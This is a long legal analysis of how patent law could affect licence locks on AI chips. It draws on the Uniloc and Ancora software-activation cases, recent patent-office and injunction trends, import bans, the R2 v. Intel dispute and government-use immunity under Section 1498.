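No court is known to have ruled on a patent for a licence lock in an AI chip. The nearest cases are about software that checks for permission before it runs. Uniloc won a $388 million verdict against Microsoft, and Ancora Technologies persuaded an appeal court that storing a software licence in a computer's start-up memory was the kind of invention a patent can cover. The patent office later found all of Uniloc's claims and every challenged Ancora claim unpatentable, but both patents had expired by then.

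### Uniloc's registration server

Uniloc's patent, US 5,490,216, covered a system meant to stop people from buying one copy of a program and installing it on several computers. Ric Richardson, the company's Australian founder, invented the system in about 1991 or 1992, according to the trial court's opinion on Justia. The US application dates from 21 September 1993. The patent office granted it in February 1996, and the patent expired on 21 September 2013.

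The Federal Circuit's *Uniloc USA v. Microsoft* (2011) explains how the system works. The user types in details such as a name and a serial number, and the program uses an algorithm to turn them into an identification number. The seller's server runs the same algorithm on the same details. If the two numbers match, the program runs in full; otherwise it runs in a "demo mode" with some features disabled. The system resembles a licence lock that slows a chip instead of stopping it, except that permission to run the full program doesn't expire.

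Uniloc sued Microsoft in 2003 over Product Activation, the feature that checked copies of Windows XP and some Office programs. Without activating, a customer could start Office 50 times, or use Windows for 30 days, before basic functions such as saving and printing stopped working. To activate the software, the customer's computer sent Microsoft a number based partly on the product key from the box. Microsoft's server calculated a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) and sent it back encrypted. The customer's computer then calculated its own hash and compared the two.

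Microsoft argued that it couldn't infringe because its customers owned the computers that did part of the work. But Uniloc sued only on claim 19, which covers "a remote registration station" and mentions the customer's computer only to describe the system the station belongs to. No one but Microsoft ran the station, so the court held that it was the sole infringer.

The parties also disputed whether Microsoft's algorithm matched the one in Uniloc's patent. The patent described combining the user's details "by addition", so the claim covered a "summation algorithm" and its equivalents. Microsoft's hash functions add numbers, but they also shift and scramble digits in ways that are hard to reverse. The trial judge thought no reasonable jury could call this summation and overturned the verdict. The Federal Circuit restored the finding of infringement. It saw no reason why every step had to be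 addition, and Microsoft had called the result a "checksum" in its own documents. A chipmaker that replaces a patented check with a more secure one may therefore still infringe.

### Why the $388 million award did not stand

Uniloc's damages expert started from an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at between $10 and $10,000. He took the lowest figure and assumed that the patent owner would receive a quarter of it. That came to $2.50 for each of 225,978,721 software licences, or about $565 million. As a check, he calculated that this total was only 2.9% of Microsoft's revenue of roughly $19 billion from the software. The jury awarded less, about $1.72 per software licence.

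The Federal Circuit rejected both parts of this reasoning. The 25% share was a rule of thumb unconnected to the facts of the case, and would have given the same starting point for a pioneering hard drive as for a tiny improvement in photographic film. The $19 billion figure was also improper, because a patent owner can base damages on the revenue from a whole product only if the patented feature is the reason customers buy it. Uniloc had conceded that nobody bought Windows for Product Activation. Microsoft's expert had said the company should pay at most $7 million, less than a fiftieth of the verdict. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

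Customers don't buy AI chips for their locks either, so the owner of a patent on a lock would struggle to justify claiming a percentage of the full price of a $40,000 H100.

The court also cleared Microsoft of wilful infringement, for which a judge can triple the damages, because Microsoft had reasonable grounds for thinking it did not infringe. This part of the ruling would help a chipmaker less today, because the Supreme Court shifted attention in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016) to what a company knew or believed when it acted. A good defence that its lawyers think of later may not be enough.

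### An older patent, and a lost priority date

Microsoft also argued that Uniloc's invention was not new, citing US 4,658,093, an older patent by Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Hellman's system produces an authorisation code from a secret key built into the computer's hardware, a random or non-repeating number, a serial number, the name of the software and the number of uses allowed. The code closely resembles an operating licence with a nonce (the random or non-repeating number) and an allowance (the number of uses).

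Hellman's system did not invalidate Uniloc's claim, which required an identifier associated with the licensee. The court found that Hellman's hardware key and random number identified only the machine. Microsoft replied that if the claim was broad enough to cover Product Activation, it must also cover Hellman's system. But Product Activation, unlike Hellman's code, used a product key supplied by the seller. The court added that an accused company can't invalidate a patent just by showing that its product resembles older technology.

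An operating licence for an AI chip needs to identify the machine, so Hellman's patent could be more useful against a newer patent on chip locks than it was against Uniloc. It would not settle every such case, because his code depends on a secret key. If the newer patent uses a public-key signature, a challenger would have to argue that replacing the secret key with a signature was obvious.

The patent office eventually found all 20 claims of Uniloc's patent unpatentable. The claims had survived two re-examinations, and the office denied two petitions for review, but it accepted one from Sega, Ubisoft and others. A panel of technical judges at the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board made the ruling in *Perfect World Entertainment Inc. v. Uniloc USA, Inc* (2016).

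Uniloc relied on two Australian applications from September and October 1992 for its priority date. The board found that they did not describe a summation algorithm, so it moved the date to September 1993. It then invalidated most of the claims over a patent granted to SoftLock Services in 1996, according to RPX's *PTAB Invalidates Uniloc Software Activation Patent Asserted in 13-Year Campaign* (2016). A US patent can count as prior art from its filing date, and SoftLock filed after Uniloc's Australian applications but before its American one. The word "summation" had been broad enough to cover Microsoft's hash functions, but the Australian applications still had to describe such an algorithm. Lee's patent on permits for AI agents may have a similar weakness.

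The Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision in October 2017, fourteen years after Uniloc sued Microsoft. According to RPX (2017), Uniloc had by then used the patent in more than 65 lawsuits against over 145 defendants.

### Ancora's licence in the BIOS

Of the patents that have been litigated, Ancora's US 6,411,941 is the closest to a firmware lock. It was filed on 1 October 1998 and expired on 1 October 2018. In claim 1, software writes a licence record into the erasable part of the memory of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a personal computer. The computer checks a program against that record and acts on the result, for instance by refusing to run the program. Changing the BIOS is harder than editing a file on a disk, and a mistake can leave the computer unable to start.

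When Ancora sued the phone maker HTC in 2016, HTC argued that the claims covered only an abstract idea, which cannot be patented under US law. The leading case on this rule is *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), about a computerised way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade fails to pay. The Supreme Court unanimously held that carrying out this old idea on an ordinary computer was not patentable. Courts now apply a two-step test. They first ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, whether its other elements add something inventive beyond routine use of a computer.

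The trial judge dismissed Ancora's case in December 2017. The Docket Report's *Software License Verification Patent Invalid Under 35 U.S.C. § 101* (2017) records his reasoning that the claim merely put data in a memory typically used to store data. The Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal on 16 November 2018. Knobbe Martens' *Federal Circuit Summaries* says the court relied on the reduced risk of hacking and on specific features of the BIOS that, according to the patent, nobody had used in this way before. Schwegman's *Ancora v HTC America* quotes the court's description of the invention as "a concrete assignment of specified functions among a computer's components to improve computer security".

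In *Ancora Technologies, Inc. v. HTC America, Inc. (Fed. Cir. 2018)*, Borella (2018) found it odd that the court applied the first step of the *Alice* test but drew an analogy with a case about the second. The decision still helps anyone trying to patent a licence lock. A claim that places the nonce, the signature check and the counter inside a security block would probably pass the test, because it assigns particular security functions to particular circuits. A claim to a server that approves renewals according to a regulator's rules would be much more vulnerable, because people have always granted permission according to rules.

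Ancora's invention had to be new and non-obvious as well as eligible. Roku, Vizio and Nintendo challenged the patent at the patent office, whose board found the disputed claims obvious from Hellman's patent combined with another on protecting a computer through its BIOS. Ancora appealed, pointing out that other companies had paid for patent licences. Such payments can be evidence against obviousness, because a company is less likely to pay for an idea that any competent engineer would have had.

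In the Federal Circuit's *Ancora Technologies, Inc. v. Roku, Inc* (2025), the judges accepted the board's reading of the older patents but sent the case back. The board had demanded proof linking the patent licences to the particular claims, and the court held that this was unnecessary when a company had paid for a licence to the patent in dispute. However, GreyB's *IPR2021-01406* lists a new decision of 22 January 2026 that again found all the challenged claims unpatentable. In February, Ancora asked the patent office's director to review that decision.

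### What an expired patent can still do

Both patents have expired, so a chipmaker could build either invention into a new AI chip in 2027 without permission. After a patent expires, its owner can sue only over earlier infringement, and can recover damages only for infringement in the six years before the lawsuit. Uniloc's last claims for damages therefore ran out in September 2019 and Ancora's in October 2024.

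Petrie's firmware lock would probably have fallen outside Ancora's claim in any case. The claim requires erasable memory, and the eFuses he suggests can't be erased. It also requires the computer to verify a program, whereas his chip checks whether it may compute at all.

Anyone can still cite the expired patents as prior art. Uniloc's patent had publicly described a server-side check by 1996, and Ancora's had described storing a licence record in firmware memory by 2002. Both predate Cryptography Research's first filing, in 2012, and Intel's, in 2019. They don't describe everything in those companies' claims, such as the two-stage key derivation that Cryptography Research's claim 1 requires. But if either company argued that its claims covered any remote permission check, a challenger could answer that the claims would then also cover what Hellman and Uniloc had already published.

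The two cases are a weaker guide to the odds in a future lawsuit. They are a small and unrepresentative sample, because most patent disputes settle before an appeal court writes an opinion. The companies that Uniloc and Ancora sued had also chosen to check software licences and could have stopped, which a chipmaker under a legal mandate could not do. No judge in either case had to consider how such a mandate would affect the value of the patent. The courts also heard no evidence about circuits or locks that have to withstand tampering by their owners.

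The timing of the rulings may matter more to chipmakers. The final ruling against Uniloc's patent came four years after the patent expired, and the board's second decision against Ancora's patent came more than seven years after that patent expired. Both owners had spent most of their patent's life collecting money or threatening to sue. A weak patent on licence locks could likewise cost chipmakers a lot of money before anyone invalidated it.

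### Challenging a patent now

A company that wants to defeat a US patent has four main routes.

| Route | Who can use it, and when | Grounds | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence in court | A company accused of infringement | Any, including eligibility | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Inter partes review | Anyone but the owner, but no later than a year after being sued | Novelty and obviousness, using patents and printed publications | More likely than not |
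| Post-grant review | Anyone but the owner, within nine months of the grant | Nearly any, including eligibility | More likely than not |
| Re-examination | Anyone, even anonymously, at almost any time | Mainly novelty and obviousness, using patents and printed publications | More likely than not |

Inter partes review ended Uniloc's patent. In that procedure, the challenger argues its case before the board, which normally decides within a year of accepting the petition. In a re-examination, the challenger usually takes no further part after making the request, and the office deals with the owner alone. The owner can then save the patent by narrowing its claims.

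A regulator would have fewer ways to challenge a patent than a chipmaker would. The Supreme Court held in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019) that federal agencies can't petition for inter partes or post-grant review, so the Commerce Department could ask only for a re-examination. Inter partes review is also limited to patents and printed publications, so a challenger could cite Intel's documents about On Demand but not the processors themselves.

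The patent office can refuse even a strong petition for review, and since early 2025 it has refused many more. It accepted over two-thirds of petitions for inter partes review in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026). RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that in February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited refusals for reasons other than the merits. In March she began deciding such refusals herself. One new reason was "settled expectations", the idea that people come to rely on a patent that has been in force for a long time. The acceptance rate fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third.

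Her successor, John Squires, took over the decisions in October 2025. By 1 December he had fully dealt with 105 petitions, of which he had refused 99 without considering the merits and accepted four (Crouch 2025, *So You're Telling Me There's a Chance*). He has also proposed a rule that, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*, would largely limit inter partes review to claims that nobody has yet challenged in litigation.

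Acceptance has since recovered somewhat. The figures in the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) add up to 314 acceptances in 823 decisions, or 38%. In the largest group, almost certainly electrical and computer patents, the office accepted 178 of 523, or 34%. But these rates cover only the challengers who still thought it worth applying. The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics May 2026* (2026) counts 367 petitions of all kinds in eight months, or about 550 a year at that pace, while Mondaq reports 1,433 for the previous financial year.

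The new policy protects older patents most. In 2025 the patent office often treated about six years in force as enough to create settled expectations, and Cryptography Research's US 10,771,448 passed that age in September 2026. A chipmaker challenging it would now have to explain why the office should hear the case, and might have to rely on re-examination or wait to be sued.

Lee's patent is easier to challenge. It is less than a year old and does not cite the 2024 papers on chip locks, so the patent office could not refuse a petition on the ground that it had already considered them. Post-grant review would also let a challenger argue that a scheme of logs, permits and approvals is an abstract idea. The petition for that review is due by 21 January 2027.

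## Could a patent owner stop deployment, and what could others do?

A patent owner who makes no chips could probably charge for a licence lock in the United States but not keep it off the market. The owner would have more power before the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports, and in Germany, where courts usually stop an infringing product. If a law required the lock, the owner might have to seek payment from the US government instead, but no court is known to have decided that question.

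### Why American courts often award only money

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something, such as selling an infringing chip. Until 2006, American courts almost always granted one when a patent owner proved that someone had infringed a valid patent. Alston & Bird's *Renewed U.S. Interest in Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (2026) puts the rate at over 90%.

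The change came in a case about online marketplaces. MercExchange owned a patent that a jury found eBay had infringed, and the appeal court thought an injunction should normally follow. Thomas (2006), in *eBay Inc. v. Mercexchange, L.L.C*, wrote for the Supreme Court that patent owners must pass the same test as anyone else who wants an injunction. Fed Circuit Blog's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C* quotes the test, under which the owner must show that:

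1. it has suffered an injury that nobody can repair;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
3. an injunction is fair, given the hardship each side would suffer;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

An owner that sells a competing product can often show that it has permanently lost customers. An owner that only licenses its patents has already put a price on its invention, so a court can order the infringer to pay a similar price, including a royalty on future sales. The Supreme Court did not rule out injunctions for owners that only license, and suggested that some universities and independent inventors might qualify for them. In 2007 Australia's national research agency won an injunction over a Wi-Fi patent, partly because the infringement had harmed its research and reputation.

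Four of the justices in *eBay* added that damages may be enough when the invention is a small part of a product and the owner is using the threat of an injunction to drive up the price of a licence. A Texas judge took this approach a month later in z4 Technologies' case against Microsoft. z4 had won $115 million over Product Activation, the software feature that Uniloc also sued over. The judge refused to stop sales of Windows and Office, because activation was a very small part of them and z4 wasn't losing customers to Microsoft.

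The same reasoning should apply to a licence lock. Customers buy an AI chip to compute, and Petrie's security blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. If a law required the lock, the chipmaker could not legally sell the chip without it, so an injunction against the lock would stop sales of the whole chip. That would increase the hardship to the chipmaker and the public, which would weaken the patent owner's case for an injunction.

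### The push to bring injunctions back

Alston & Bird cite a study that found permanent injunctions had fallen since 2006 by 91.2% for patent owners without products and by 66.7% for those with products. The Trump administration wants to reverse the trend. In 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office supported Radian Memory Systems, which had asked a Texas court to stop Samsung selling certain solid-state drives. They argued that every patent is a unique asset and that judges and juries struggle to calculate a fair royalty. According to RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government's Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025), Radian withdrew its request that July, so the judge never ruled on it.

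The same judge did rule in a later case against Samsung. Collision Communications, which makes no products, had won more than $445 million over wireless patents and wanted to stop sales of the infringing phones and tablets. The two agencies supported injunctions for owners like Collision. Crouch (2026), in *Intitled to Tie Him Up*, explains that Collision went further than the agencies, citing eighteenth-century English court practice to argue that continuing infringement is always an irreparable injury.

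The judge refused the injunction in May 2026 (Schliep, 2026, *After Feds' Input, Gilstrap Denies Injunction In $445M IP Case*). *Why Collision v. Samsung Is Actually A Win For Patent Owners* (Akhlaghi, 2026) reports that Collision failed on hardship and the public interest, and that the judge accepted that an owner without products might qualify for an injunction in another case. The owner of a lock patent would probably have trouble with the same two parts of the test. Collision appealed, and in September leading technology companies urged the Federal Circuit to deny the injunction (Kass, 2026, *Big Tech Backs Samsung At Fed. Circ. Over Patent Injunctions*).

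Congress could change the law more directly by passing the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, a one-sentence bill that two senators reintroduced in 2025. Courts would then presume that a patent owner who proves infringement should get an injunction, though the infringer could try to prove otherwise. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, opposes the administration's approach, arguing that most technology patent lawsuits come from companies that acquire patents to extract payments. If the bill passed, or Collision won its appeal on the broad historical argument, a patent owner with no product could credibly threaten to halt sales of an AI chip.

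### Import bans

The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can order customs officers to turn away infringing goods. It can't award damages, and it doesn't apply the *eBay* test. It usually decides within about a year and a half, often before a court would reach trial. Its power to block imports matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading ones.

Nvidia has already faced such a ban, at the request of Rambus, which now owns Cryptography Research. Rambus earned most of its income from patent licences, and its complaint concerned the memory controllers in Nvidia's graphics chips. The commission ordered a ban in July 2010, and Nvidia took a patent licence the following month so that it could keep importing. A memory controller is only one part of a graphics chip, so under *eBay* a court might well have awarded Rambus only money.

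The commission protects American industries, so an owner must show that one exists for the patented invention. Normally, the owner or a licensed company must make a real product that uses the patent. There must also be enough American investment in that product or in exploiting the patent, such as spending on factories, staff, research or licensing. The Federal Circuit made the investment requirement easier to meet in 2025 by ruling that spending on staff can count even if they work in sales or warehousing. Rambus could probably meet both requirements if somebody sold a chip that used its lock patent. The Crown and the Cross, which owns Lee's patent on permits for AI agents, would need to show that a real system used those permits, or that somebody was well on the way to building one.

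The commission must also consider public health and welfare, competition, American production of similar goods, and consumers. It has very rarely refused a ban on these grounds. In 1984 it refused a temporary ban on special hospital beds for burn patients because the patent owner couldn't supply enough of them. Alston & Bird report that in a recent case about memory chips, the Justice Department and the patent office argued for a narrower exception, limited to "truly extraordinary circumstances related to public health or safety".

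A ban on every chip with a legally required lock might meet even that standard, because data centres would have no lawful chips to import. But if AMD had a patent licence and Nvidia did not, the commission could ban Nvidia's chips and buyers could still import AMD's. The first company to take a patent licence could therefore make a ban on its competitors' chips more likely.

The president has 60 days to cancel an import ban for policy reasons, and the infringer can usually keep importing during that time if it posts a bond. Presidents seldom cancel bans, but in 2013 the Obama administration cancelled one that Samsung had won against Apple over some older iPhones and iPads. An administration that had required a lock on AI chips would have a strong reason to cancel a ban on those chips, though it might prefer to let the threat of a ban push the chipmaker to settle with the patent owner.

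### How R2 stopped Intel in Germany

R2 Semiconductor, a small Californian company, used a German injunction to put pressure on Intel after failing in the United States. It sued in November 2022 over the circuit that regulates voltage inside many of Intel's Core and Xeon processors, according to JUVE Patent's *Dusseldorf court hands Intel a sales ban in R2 Semiconductor chip dispute*. It sought a halt to sales, a recall, the destruction of infringing stock, and damages.

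The Düsseldorf Regional Court granted all of R2's requests on 7 February 2024. R2's lawyers, Bardehle Pagenberg (2024), report that the court also ruled against three leading makers of laptops, desktop computers and servers. Intel said it would appeal, and a spokesperson pointed out that R2 had already lost a case against Intel in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2024, carrying a Reuters report).

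German courts normally grant an injunction once a patent owner proves infringement. Since 2021 judges have been able to refuse one that would cause disproportionate hardship, but they rarely do. Germany also has separate courts for infringement and validity, so a company can be barred from selling a product before the patent's validity has been decided. According to Bloomberg Law's *Intel, R2 Semiconductor Each Take on Risk in German Patent Fight*, Intel complained that the regional court ruled on infringement without the benefit of the patent court's interpretation of a disputed phrase, which was issued only days before the regional court's hearing. R2's chief executive said he was prepared to enforce the injunction if Intel would not negotiate.

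The two companies settled in August 2024 on confidential terms. Managing IP's *Intel v R2 Semiconductor* reports that Intel had valued the dispute at $780 million and infers that the settlement was of a similar size. That inference is a guess, because a company can pay much less than it estimates is at stake. Intel had won in Britain, but that did not lift the German injunction. It acknowledged in a quarterly report that enforcement could disrupt its own and its customers' businesses in Europe.

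The owner of a patent on a silicon lock could likewise seek an injunction in Germany. Like a voltage regulator, the lock would be a small circuit that a chipmaker can't remove from finished chips. The owner would need a patent that covers Germany, and the injunction would stop sales there but not in Virginia or Taiwan. Even so, a chipmaker might pay for a worldwide patent licence to keep its European customers.

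The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, could extend the threat to more countries because it can issue one injunction covering Germany, France, Italy and other member states. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that describes the court's injunctions as near-automatic and questions whether this is justified for products that contain many patented inventions. The paper also reports that nearly half of the court's plaintiffs are based in the United States.

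### When the owner has to sue the government

Under Section 1498, a US law, a patent owner can't stop work that someone does for the federal government with its consent. The owner can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" from the government in the Court of Federal Claims. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, confirms that the owner can't get an injunction or sue the contractor directly. The owner also can't get triple damages from the government.

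Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918, after the Supreme Court let a patent owner sue a shipbuilder that was making destroyers for the navy. The protection still covers ordinary government contracts. *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (Crouch, 2026) describes the protection as a main reason defence technology produces so few patent lawsuits.

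A chipmaker under a legal mandate might have no government contract. It would then have to show that the government had consented to the infringement, and that making or using the lock was "for the Government". Its best precedent is the Federal Circuit's *Iris Corporation v. Japan Airlines Corporation* (2014). IRIS had patented a way of making identity documents that contain a chip, and sued Japan Airlines for examining passengers' electronic passports, which US law required the airline to do.

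Everyone in the case, including the government, agreed that the airline could not obey the law without doing what IRIS complained of. The court treated this legal duty as the government's consent. It also held that the passport checks were for the government, because they improved border security and saved the government work. The government's lawyer had argued that if the airline didn't check passports, the government would have to. It did not matter that the airline also benefited from the checks. *The Government Made Me Do It*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the ruling as an expansion of Section 1498 to private companies that perform "quasi-governmental functions" without a government contract.

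The main precedent on the other side is *Larson v. United States* (Tidwell, 1992). Lester Larson had patented a plastic splint, and sued the government because doctors used it on patients whose treatment was covered by Medicare and similar programmes. He argued that Section 1498 applied, which would have required the government to pay him. The court rejected the claim because the medical care was for the benefit of the patients, and paying for it didn't make the government the beneficiary.

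Larson also failed to show consent. The programmes paid for necessary treatment but did not tell doctors which splint to use, and the government produced sixteen alternatives. The judge said courts will infer consent if the government contracts for work to certain specifications, nobody can meet them without infringing, and the government has some knowledge of the infringement.

The Federal Circuit is considering how broadly to read "for the Government". The US Army bought about 500 million doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine under a contract that expressly consented to the use of patented inventions. In February 2026 a trial judge followed *Larson* and held that most doses were for the patients, so the patent owners could sue Moderna directly (IPWatchdog's *Judge Wolson Issues Key Summary Judgment Ruling on Eve of Trial* (2026)). Moderna was protected from such a suit only for the roughly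 six million doses that went to government employees.

Moderna agreed to pay $950 million and may owe up to $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal on this point, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that a purchase under a government contract necessarily benefits the government, whoever receives the goods. The department says *Larson* was different because Medicare only reimbursed costs and did not control the choice of splint. At the hearing on 5 November, one judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's work wasn't for the government (Schliep, *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*, 2026). No decision was known by early December.

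### A chip sold at home under a mandate

Suppose Congress required every data-centre AI chip sold in the United States to have a licence lock, and a Virginia data centre bought compliant chips. The strongest argument for protection is that the lock would do little for the data centre, whose owner would rather have a chip that never stops working. The government would want the lock, as it wanted the passport checks, and without it would need more inspectors to find out who was using the chips.

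However, most safety laws require private companies to build things that the public wants. Carmakers fit airbags because a federal rule requires it, but the airbags protect drivers. If every such duty counted as work for the government, taxpayers would owe royalties on many ordinary products. A court might avoid that result by treating the lock as a condition of selling chips rather than as work for the government.

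The Justice Department's brief cites an older case that would help the patent owner. In that case, an oil company leased offshore drilling rights from the government and needed its approval for the method of installing platforms. The drilling still wasn't for the government, because the government had not sought it or required the company to do it. A chipmaker would answer that deciding who may use a dangerous technology resembles border control much more than oil drilling does.

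Whether the government has consented to infringement depends on how it writes the rule. If the rule prescribed a nonce and a signed reply, and a patent covered every such lock, a chipmaker could not comply without infringing, which would closely resemble *IRIS*. If the rule required only that a chip stop without current authorisation, the patent owner could point to the serial-number lock as an alternative, much as the government pointed to sixteen other splints. A flexible rule would therefore make the patent easier to avoid, but a chipmaker that still infringed would find it harder to claim the government's consent.

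Even a favourable ruling might not fully protect chipmakers. Section 1498 covers the use and manufacture of an invention, but does not mention selling or importing it. A data centre clearly uses the lock, but a chipmaker with a factory in Taiwan mostly imports and sells it. The chipmaker would have to persuade a court that the protection for its customers' use extends to supplying them.

The government's view would carry some weight. It supported the airline in *IRIS*, and the court said this support reinforced its conclusion but was not decisive. In *Larson*, where the government was defending itself against a claim for money, it argued the opposite. A regulator that wanted to protect chipmakers could state its consent in the rule, but it would still have to persuade a court that the lock was for the government.

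Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating in the mandate that work on a required lock is done for the United States. It could also copy the Clean Air Act, which lets courts order patent owners to grant licences on reasonable terms if companies need the patent to meet certain pollution limits and have no reasonable alternative. But the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has a special rule for semiconductor technology, which lets governments override patents only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. A compulsory licence for commercial AI chips would invite the objection that it breaks this rule, whether in the United States or in another member country.

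### A lock added by choice

If Nvidia added a lock to win customers or head off regulation, Section 1498 would almost certainly not protect the company. The government would not have required the lock or consented to any infringement, and approval in a speech would not count as consent. The patent owner could bring an ordinary infringement suit against Nvidia and its customers.

A lock required by an export licence falls in between. *Intellectual Property Lessons from the Government Contracting Industry May Take Center Stage* notes that courts typically find consent when a company had to choose between infringing a patent and breaking the law or its contract. An exporter could sell the chips at home instead, so the patent owner would compare it to the oil company that chose to lease drilling rights. But Japan Airlines could also have stopped flying to the United States, and the court still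 found consent. The question would matter only for chips that infringe in the United States before export.

| Situation | Has the government consented? | Is the lock "for the Government"? |
|---|---|---|
| Law requires a method that a patent covers | Probably | Unsettled |
| Law requires a lock but allows other methods | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| Export licence requires a lock | Doubtful | Doubtful |
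| Chipmaker adds a lock by choice | No | Probably not |
| Federal agency buys locked chips for its own use, under a contract with a consent clause | Yes | Yes |

The government could also create a contract with chipmakers, for example by paying them to supply locks or run the servers that issue operating licences. If the Federal Circuit accepts the Justice Department's argument in the Moderna case, such a contract would, if it included a consent clause, give chipmakers much firmer protection than a legal duty alone.

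### Redesign or payment

A chipmaker can redesign its lock to fall outside a patent claim. This is easier in firmware, which the manufacturer can update after sale, than in silicon, where a change would require a new version of the chip and perhaps years of delay. After the trade commission banned imports of some Apple Watches in 2023, Apple kept selling them in the United States by disabling the disputed blood-oxygen feature. A chipmaker under a mandate couldn't disable the lock, but it could replace a nonce with serial numbers if the rule allowed both. A court that grants an injunction can postpone it to allow time for a redesign and order a royalty in the meantime.

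The cost of redesign also limits what a chipmaker would pay for a patent licence. If a new design would cost $30 million and the chipmaker expects to sell three million chips before the patent expires, it should pay no more than $10 a chip. But the patent owner could demand far more if a regulation required the patented method, because the alternative to a licence would be to stop selling chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

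When a patent covers part of a technical standard, the Federal Circuit requires damages to reflect the value of the invention, not the value added by the standard's widespread adoption. A chipmaker could ask a court to apply the same rule to a patented lock that the law requires. That seems fair, but the rule grew out of voluntary standards, and the court has not yet applied it to a lock. A regulator could avoid the problem by searching for patents before choosing a method and by keeping at least one unpatented method legal.

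### Publishing and pledging

Anyone who designs a useful lock can publish it to stop others from patenting it later. The publication needs a reliable date and enough detail for an engineer to build the lock. Ideally, it should appear where patent examiners will find it, since Lee's patent cites none of the 2024 papers on chip locks. It should also cover the obvious variations, because a paper that describes only a random nonce leaves more room for a patent on a counter than one that describes both.

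An inventor who publishes a design before applying for a patent can lose the right to one in Europe, which has no general grace period like the American one. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants the design to be free for anyone to use.

Publishing doesn't remove patents that already exist, but their owners can pledge not to enforce them. Tesla did this for electric cars in 2014, promising not to sue anyone who used its technology in good faith. Intel joined the Open COVID Pledge in 2020, letting others use its patents for free for a limited time to fight the pandemic. A similar pledge for chip locks would be most useful if Intel and Rambus both joined, since they own the closest filings.

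Chipmakers would have to read a pledge's conditions carefully, because a phrase like "good faith" leaves room for argument. The company that made the pledge might also sell its patents later to somebody who disputes it. A signed patent licence is safer because it normally binds later owners. Neither affects anybody else's patents.

### Open designs and standards

A chipmaker could build its lock on technology whose developers have already agreed on patent terms. These terms vary widely and bind only the people and companies that agreed to them.

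Caliptra is an open-source design for a small circuit that checks a chip's firmware and supports attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. Its code is licensed under Apache 2.0, so each contributor grants users a free patent licence for its own contributions. A user who sues anyone over patents in the design loses the patent licence. These terms protect chipmakers well against patent suits from other contributors, but not from an outsider such as Lee, and they don't cover a usage meter that a chipmaker adds later.

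The Trusted Computing Group writes the specification for the security chips found in most personal computers. Its members agree to license one another the patents needed to follow its specifications, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They may still charge for these licences, and can disagree about what is reasonable. Alston & Bird report that no owner of a standard-essential patent has won an injunction against infringement in a US court since *eBay*, so disputes there are usually about price.

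The IETF, which published the attestation document discussed earlier, asks for less. Participants must disclose patents they know of that may cover their contributions. The patent owner can state the terms on which it will license them, but does not have to offer a licence at all. A government that wrote an IETF document into law would therefore need to check the disclosures and ask the owners for firm commitments.

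None of these groups is known to have published a standard for renewable operating licences. Their patent terms would cover familiar parts such as secure boot and attestation, but the lock would need new commitments. The best time to ask for those commitments is before a regulator adopts the standard, while participants are still competing to have their methods included.

### What a safety-minded owner could do

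An owner who wants locks to spread could grant every chipmaker a free patent licence, perhaps one that ends for any company that sues others over lock patents. This would do more to spread them than a private promise not to sue, because a company planning a new chip needs certainty years before it sells the chip.

The owner could also set conditions, such as licensing a silicon lock only to chipmakers that let several regulators share the signing key, or that publish the design for inspection. Because of patent exhaustion, any restriction on how data centres used the chips they had bought would have to be in a contract or a law.

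An owner who thinks kill switches are dangerous might instead refuse to license anyone. This would show that the owner was not simply after money, which could help with the first two parts of the *eBay* test. A court could still refuse an injunction because of hardship or the public interest. Refusing everyone would also make an import ban harder to get, because there might be no American product that used the patent. Germany would offer the best chance of stopping sales. In the United States, refusal would more likely cause delay and legal costs than prevent a lock the government was determined to have.

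A patent owner's refusal to license could also lead chipmakers to use less safe locks. If the patent covered a well-tested lock that several regulators could control together, chipmakers might instead use one with a single issuer, which would be easier to abuse.
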